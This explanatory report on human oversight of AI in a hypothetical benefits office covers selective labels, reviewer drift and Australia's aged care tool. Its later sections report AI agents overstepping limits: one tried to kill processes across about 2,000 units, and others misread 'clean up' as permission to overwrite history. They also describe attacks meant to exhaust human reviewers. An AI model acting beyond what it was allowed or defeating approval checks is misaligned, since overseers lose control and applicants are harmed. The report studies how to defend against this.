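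The same records can make the AI seem better than it is. Sühr and colleagues point out that companies typically judge a diagnostic model by how well it matches doctors' diagnoses, including the wrong ones. At the benefits office, caseworkers accept 961 recommendations in 1,000, so by this measure the AI would appear to be 96.1% accurate, although its true accuracy is 95%. If caseworkers accepted every recommendation without reading it, the AI would appear to be 100% accurate. A new version that recognised the carers' exemption would score lower than the old one.

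### Outcomes that nobody sees

Using real outcomes instead of staff decisions avoids this problem but creates another, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Similarly, an employer sees how well candidates perform only if it hires them (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in fields including medical testing, child welfare, policing and financial auditing.

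*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates the wrong probability. The lender wants to know how likely any applicant is to repay, but the model estimates this only for applicants whom a loan officer already expected to repay.

The benefits office might check its grants against tax records at the end of the year. Suppose 100 seasonal workers applied, and the office granted 40 claims and refused 60. The tax records show that 36 of the 40 qualified. Nobody checks the refusals, but 30 of those applicants also qualified, so the true qualification rate is 66%. If the supplier trains the AI only on the grants, the AI will learn a rate of 90%. If the supplier also includes the refusals and treats them all as correct, the AI will learn a rate of 36%.

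Statistical methods can only partly correct this, because caseworkers act on facts missing from the log. A caseworker may grant one claim after a phone call and refuse another with an identical record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the range of possible answers, unless researchers add assumptions about the missing cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. If caseworkers receive files at random, a lenient one will grant some claims that a strict one would refuse, and the outcomes of those claims provide some evidence about the strict caseworker's refusals. There are still no such outcomes for applicants whom every caseworker would refuse.

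### When the reviewer's own judgement shifts

Repeated exposure to an AI can also change how people judge cases before they see its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reproduced the whole feedback loop on a small scale. They showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

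Another 50 people worked through 300 sets with this model. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. Since they gave these before seeing the model's answer for that set, they were not simply copying it.

People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no significant drift. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those working with the AI. The AI label accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's, participants' first answers still drifted, but only to 55.3%.

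The model exaggerated the bias because its training data were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it classified every case as "more sad", because the lean was the only pattern it could learn. This suggests an office should be most careful with decisions that caseworkers often disagree on, such as whether to believe an applicant's explanation for a missing document.

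Suppose half of these explanations deserve rejection, caseworkers reject 53%, and an AI trained on their decisions rejects 65%. If the caseworkers' judgments shifted as the participants' did, they would later reject about 61% before seeing the AI's recommendation. An office that then used these initial decisions as independent data to train the next AI would pass on the current AI's bias.

The experiment used quick judgements of faces, while caseworkers have papers and written rules. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the drift lasted. In another of their experiments, an accurate algorithm made people's independent judgements more accurate, so exposure to an algorithm is not harmful in itself. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

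The closest independent evidence is mixed. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, the AI always misclassified one type of tissue sample. After the researchers switched the AI off, students who had been told nothing about its accuracy got that type wrong 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the mirror-image type. On new samples with no right answer, they followed the AI's bias only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

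In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 participants across four experiments for their first impressions of strangers' faces. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, while recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias. The researchers measured these effects while the advice was on the screen, so the experiments don't show whether they last.

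### Better training data and what they cost

Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify decisions before the decisions are used for training, or following up on cases to see how they turned out. At a minimum, they would train only on decisions that are probably correct. The benefits office has four ways to get better data.

| Remedy | What it deals with | What remains | Weekly cost |
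|---|---|---|---|
| Use first decisions on 50 random files, recorded before the caseworker sees the AI's answer | Anchoring on that file | Caseworkers' own errors and long-term drift | €300 |
| Have a second person decide the same 50 files without the AI's answer | Most individual errors | Errors that both people share | €600, plus a panel for disagreements |
| Investigate 20 random borderline refusals | Missing outcomes | Refusals that were not borderline | €360 at an hour each |
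| Check all 39 overrides before using them for training | Wrong corrections | Errors that caseworkers never noticed | €468 |

The office already pays for the first decisions, which serve as practice, and for the override checks, which test whether review is worthwhile. The other two remedies add €960 a week, compared with the €6,000 in staff time that the AI is supposed to save.

If each person independently gets 4% of files wrong, both will be wrong on only about one file every three months. To guard against drift, the second person should be someone who does not work with the AI every day, perhaps from an office that has not adopted it. In a year, the sample would contain 2,600 files, including about 130 that the AI got wrong. The office should keep these files for testing and give the supplier the checked overrides for training, because a model's results on files it has already learned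 from are a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

A method that takes less work is to learn from staff decisions only where experts consistently agree, and from outcomes elsewhere. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this approach in simulations, some of which included experts with a shared bias. It performed best in every case except the one its designers had identified as its failure mode. Measuring agreement takes no extra work, but the method would not help the carers, because nearly every caseworker refused them and the AI would learn from that agreement.

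Lenders can also obtain missing outcomes by approving a few borderline applicants at random. If a lender refuses 200 borderline applications a month, it could approve ten of them by lottery and treat each result as representing 20 applicants. If three of the ten default at a cost of €3,000 each and the other seven earn €500 each, the experiment costs €5,500 a month. After a year, the lender would know the default rate to within about eight percentage points. The experiment would also harm some borrowers by giving them loans they could not repay.

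A benefits office generally can't do this, because the law sets out who qualifies. It doesn't need to, since a caseworker can establish whether a refused applicant was eligible. Investigating refusals also lets the office pay people it wrongly turned away.

### Reports that lead to a rule or a halt

Retraining is too slow for a fault that is already harming applicants. Suppose a caseworker overrides a refusal because a new payslip format shows pay for the year so far where the AI expects pay for the month. The override helps that applicant, but to help the others, the caseworker has to report the fault, describing the format and how to recognise it. Reports should cover near misses, which staff catch before a decision takes effect, and incidents, in which an applicant has already received a wrong decision.

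Somebody outside the team should read the report, because colleagues may have grown used to the fault. The compliance officer could also search the past month's files for the same format. If there are 40 such files, and the AI got 25 wrong and caseworkers caught ten of those errors, 15 applicants received the wrong decision. Deciding all 40 again would cost €480, while leaving the 15 errors uncorrected would cost €6,000 at the office's usual valuation.

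The office can then start sending every payslip in that format to a caseworker the same afternoon and retrain the system later. It needs to suspend the system only if it can't tell which files the fault affects. This is a more useful trigger for suspension than a fixed number of reports, because one report of a fault that can't be traced to particular files may be more serious than ten about the same payslip.

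The caseworker should hear what the investigation found. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) concludes from earlier research that people need feedback on performance to learn where an AI is strong or weak, but that too many warnings lead them to ignore important ones. A short weekly summary would probably work better than an alert about every report.

### Australia's aged care assessments

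Complaints from staff and others about an Australian assessment tool led to a change of procedure in 2026. The Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much government-funded care an older person receives. Assessors collect information about the person's health and circumstances, and the tool calculates the funding level. According to ANAO, the national audit office, the tool applies a rules-based algorithm, so it is not machine learning.

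Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors could override the tool, but the department removed that option before the tool became mandatory in November 2025. By June 2026, people had requested 989 reviews, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The department had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) records hundreds of complaints and concerns from assessors, families and advocacy groups.

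In July the minister, Sam Rae, announced that the officials who sign off assessments would be able to refer cases to the head of the department when the tool did not capture a person's needs. Rae expected few such cases, partly because only 0.5% of 260,000 assessments had led to a request for review (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, transcript of *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people may not know when a result is wrong. Of the reviews that upheld or changed the result, 59% changed it, although people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result.

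Staff reports did not achieve this alone. The interviewer pointed out that the Senate had been close to voting on a bill to restore the override. The change is also limited, because officials can refer a case but can't substitute their own decision. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a further change that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. An assessor who can change only the inputs may be tempted to adjust them until the tool produces a suitable result. The file would then misdescribe the person and could mislead anyone who learns from the records.

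### When the model or the law changes

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian government bodies, criticised the aged care system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* reports that the department had defended the assessment tool by citing 22,000 trials of its questions and more than 200,000 earlier assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials predated the current version of the tool and the current law. It did not check whether the tool gave people the right results.

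The benefits office would have the same gap in its evidence if its supplier replaced the model after the pre-launch trial. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change and let the office keep the old version while it tests the new one. For two weeks, the new version could process live files without showing anyone its recommendations. If the two versions disagreed on 60 of 2,000 files, exactly one would be right about each, because the only answers are grant and refuse. The office could compare their accuracy by investigating those 60 files for €720, instead of all 2,000 for €24,000.

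If the new version were right on 40 of the 60, the office could be fairly confident that it was better overall. The office should still read the other 20, because they might all come from carers or seasonal workers. Caseworkers have learned to spot the old version's mistakes, so they also need practice spotting the new one's.

A change in the law calls for the same test, even if the software has not changed. Another Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, cancelled the benefits of unemployed people who did not meet their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* examined why the employment department had not updated its policies and processes to reflect a change in the law. Information Age, a technology publication, reports that the system had cancelled benefits unlawfully for two years before anyone discovered the error.

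The head of the department then paused cancellations, but the system automatically cut off another 45 people. When the benefits office orders a halt, it should therefore check the same day that the system has stopped issuing every type of decision the halt was meant to cover.

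## Can people still approve actions when AI agents work at speed?

A halt helps less if the system has already taken hundreds of actions, which is a particular risk with AI agents. The office's procedure is written for an AI that makes one recommendation on a file and then waits. An agent can send a letter, change a record and schedule a payment within a minute. Many agents stop to request permission before steps like these.

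Suppose the imaginary benefits office adds an agent. Caseworkers still decide whether to grant or refuse each application, but the agent does the work around the decision, such as requesting missing documents, correcting contact details, writing to employers and scheduling payments. The office handles 200 files a day, and the agent asks for permission twice per file, or 400 times a day. At 30 seconds per request, answering them all takes 3 hours 20 minutes.

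These requests can be harder to judge than a recommendation. A request to change the address on a file looks harmless even if the agent opened the wrong person's file three steps earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could follow. The approver is often the person who wants the task finished. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) adds that agents work fast across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through later steps.

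### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues took the term from earlier work, including *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 post by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic. Approval fatigue can occur without automation bias. For example, a caseworker may have little faith in the agent and still click "approve" because the last 300 requests were fine.

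*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Its hypothetical example compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each carefully with one who gets hundreds and approves a malicious action among them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. Attackers could also cause it deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary.

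Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents lose the skills and alertness that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on older research into automation, newer studies of AI use and developers' accounts of their own boredom, but contains no measurements of its own. The best figures on approvals come from Anthropic.

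### What Anthropic measured

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to request approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to the engineers' post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so careful users would also have approved nearly all of them.

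If a procedure requires too many approvals, users may avoid them altogether. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched approval requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

Anthropic also ran the equivalent of a test case. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. An automatic check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

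| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both human approval and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic check alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, so the fall may partly reflect a different mix of testers.

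The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage anything of their own, so their detection rate may be lower than it would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. Even so, modest differences in care would not explain a gap this large.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's report on its own workforce, found that by August 2026 the agents that staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the report's estimates that one person would need 12 hours to read a week of their own agents' output in marketing and communications, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Hochstein also relays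 an engineer's complaint that agents signal urgency badly, like children who ask for help with a juice box as desperately as others ask for help with a bleeding finger.

Managing agents has become a larger part of the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of staff's interactive sessions spent on "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, says the rise took six months. Meta-work includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and building tools to monitor them, so it is a poor measure of time spent on approvals. Some of the increase may reflect better oversight.

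The measurement is also rough. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean account of the report, an automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. Anthropic published no raw data, and the company tripled in size within a year. In the report, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, but Neely points out that this figure may include nights when the person had gone home. All these figures describe one company and the users of its products, mostly programmers. Caseworkers may behave differently, but no comparable figures exist for a benefits office.

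### Fewer requests, sorted by harm

The main way to reduce approval fatigue is to request fewer approvals and choose more carefully which actions need them. Approval tiers sort an agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether the office could undo it, whereas a routing rule sorts files by the AI's chance of error.

| Harm if wrong | Can the office undo it? | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
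| Small | Yes | Sort documents, draft a letter, correct a phone number | Runs, with a log |
| Small | No | Ask an applicant for a payslip | Runs, with a log; caseworkers check a sample |
| Serious | For a limited time | Schedule a payment for tomorrow | Waits in a queue where any caseworker can cancel it |
| Serious | No | Send personal data to a new recipient, delete a record, change bank details on payment day | A caseworker approves it first |

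An agent should be unable to take some actions even with approval, such as switching off the log or widening its own access. The office should block these actions in the software, because the agent might not follow an instruction to avoid them.

If the last row of the table covers 20 of the 400 daily requests, a caseworker can spend five minutes on each of the 20, which is enough to open the file and see why the agent wants to act. This takes 1 hour 40 minutes, half the time of the original arrangement. The office could use the time saved to check 20 of the other 380 actions in the log, also for five minutes each. It would then make 40 careful checks in the 3 hours 20 minutes it used to spend on 400 quick ones.

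The number of files matters as well as the type of action. Changing one phone number is trivial, but changing 1,000 from a faulty list could cut off contact with most of a week's applicants. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of its computing system before the automatic check stopped it. The benefits office could require approval for any action that affects more than 20 files, even if the same action would be harmless on one file.

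For large jobs, a caseworker could approve a plan instead of each step. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than danger, but they show that users read plans and judge them. If a benefit rule changes and the agent has to write to 300 applicants, the caseworker could approve the list of applicants, the wording and three finished letters.

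However, an agent may not follow the plan that a person approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the actions that followed. The software should therefore stop the agent if it tries to write to a 301st applicant or change a record that is not in the plan.

Agents can also misread permission. When Anthropic's automatic check let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work did not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. At the benefits office, an applicant who writes "please sort out my payments" has not asked for a change of bank account. The approval screen should show the applicant's exact words next to the action.

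### Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance takes a similar approach. The digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as the first comprehensive guide for organisations that deploy agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and assigning responsibilities to users.

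According to a summary on Mondaq, an organisation limits risk by restricting the agent's autonomy and the tools and systems it can use. A person then gives approval at significant checkpoints or before sensitive actions, and the requests should be "contextual and digestible". For the benefits office, this could mean a one-screen request showing what will change, for whom and why, and how long the office has to reverse it.

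*The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a separate document on research priorities, describes a useful feature of Amazon's agent platform. Besides confirming an action, a person can take back control and change the action's details before it runs. A caseworker who sees the right payment assigned to the wrong month could correct the month instead of rejecting the request and waiting for another.

Singapore's framework also suggests written procedures for the agent itself. The organisation defines the steps and constrains the agent to follow them. The agent then takes fewer actions that nobody foresaw, so the office can sort more actions into tiers in advance. The agent also loses some of the flexibility that makes agents useful, but this matters less in a benefits office, which has to treat applicants alike, than in a research laboratory.

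Baker McKenzie reports that an update to the framework on 20 May 2026 added case studies and advice on topics such as automation bias. Case studies can show that organisations are able to apply the framework, but not that its checkpoints catch more harmful actions. An organisation that adopts the framework still has to choose and test its own checkpoints.

### A stop that works

If 380 actions a day run without approval, staff need a way to stop the agent when they notice something wrong in the log. The longer this takes, the more damage the agent can do. An agent that acts every ten seconds will take 60 more actions if a caseworker has to spend ten minutes finding a manager who can stop it, but only six if the caseworker can press a stop button within a minute.

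The stop button should cut off the agent's access to the office's systems, because a typed instruction to stop works only if the faulty agent obeys it. The button also has to stop any other agents the first one has started and any actions already queued, such as tomorrow's payments.

The office could test all this in its twice-yearly outage drill. It could let the agent work on copies of old files, press the button without warning and count the actions that still go through. The drill should also show whether staff can tell from the log which tasks the agent left half done.

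A system can pause automatically for human approval. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approvals after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent has misunderstood the task or that someone has tampered with its instructions, so a person who gets a request only then has good reason to read it.

Office clauses for the agent might read:

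1. Access. The agent can reach only the systems its tasks require. It cannot change its own access or the log.
2. Approval. A caseworker approves every action on the published list and any action affecting more than 20 files. Silence never counts as approval.
3. Volume. If approvals exceed 20 a day for a week, the team leader reviews the list and the staffing. Caseworkers do not speed up.
4. Log checks. Each day a caseworker checks 20 logged actions, chosen at random, and reverses any mistakes.
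5. Stop. Any caseworker may stop the agent without permission. Only the team leader may restart it.
6. New actions. A caseworker approves the first 100 actions of each new type before the team leader decides on its tier.

Clause 6 preserves the early benefits of approvals. Neely notes that staff learn what a system does by reading every output at the start. These checks also provide some evidence about the error rate, though less than it may seem. If careful checks find no mistakes in 100 actions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. If a mistake costs €10 to put right, the expected loss is then at most €0.30 per action, less than the €1.50 in staff time for a five-minute check. If a mistake costs €400, the expected loss could be €12 per action, so approval should stay.

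### The last look before an action takes effect

The strongest objection to removing approvals is that only they let a person see an action before it takes effect. Whoever draws up the tiers has to predict which actions are dangerous, which is hard because agents are useful for taking steps that nobody specified. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot list every possible failure in advance and that checking finished work misses some failures, so people have to supervise agents while they run. Their remedies include limits on autonomy and approval for consequential actions, so they do not defend asking for approval at every step.

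An automatic check may also miss actions that a careful person would catch. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's engineers accepted that the automatic check is arguably worse than manual review for someone who reads every request carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

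Supporters of fewer approvals can reply that a final human check protects applicants only if the person actually examines the request. At a detection rate of 5%, people approve 19 of every 20 dangerous requests. Anthropic also reports evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

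People may also shift from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring agents and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stop the harmful actions, though.

Much of the disagreement is about what share of harmful actions fall on the approval list and what share of those staff catch. Suppose caseworkers catch 14% of harmful actions when they review all 400 requests. If the list contains 60% of the harmful actions, they need to catch more than 23% of those (14% divided by 60%) to stop more harm in advance than they did by reviewing every request. This seems achievable if they have ten times as long for each request. If the list contains only 20% of the harmful actions, they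 need to catch more than 70% of those. A list that covers the most damaging actions can still be worthwhile at lower catch rates, and the office can reverse some of the harmful actions left off the list after finding them in the log.

A trial could measure both. Caseworkers would approve everything in some weeks and only the list in others, in random order. The office would plant harmful requests that the system never carries out. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the detection rate from 14% to 50%, it would need about 25 planted requests under each arrangement, or five weeks of each at one a day. Noticing a rise to only 25% would take about 200 under each, so several offices would have to share the work. One planted request among 20 is also far more noticeable than one among 400, and might make caseworkers more alert than usual.

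To find the share of harm that the list misses, someone has to check the logged actions and follow up on what happened to the applicants. Checking a random sample of 20 actions a day will reveal common mistakes but seldom a rare disaster, so offices using the same agent would need to pool their incident reports. If most serious incidents came from actions nobody had thought to list, the case for requiring approval for more actions would be much stronger, but only if staff caught the harmful ones when asked to approve them.
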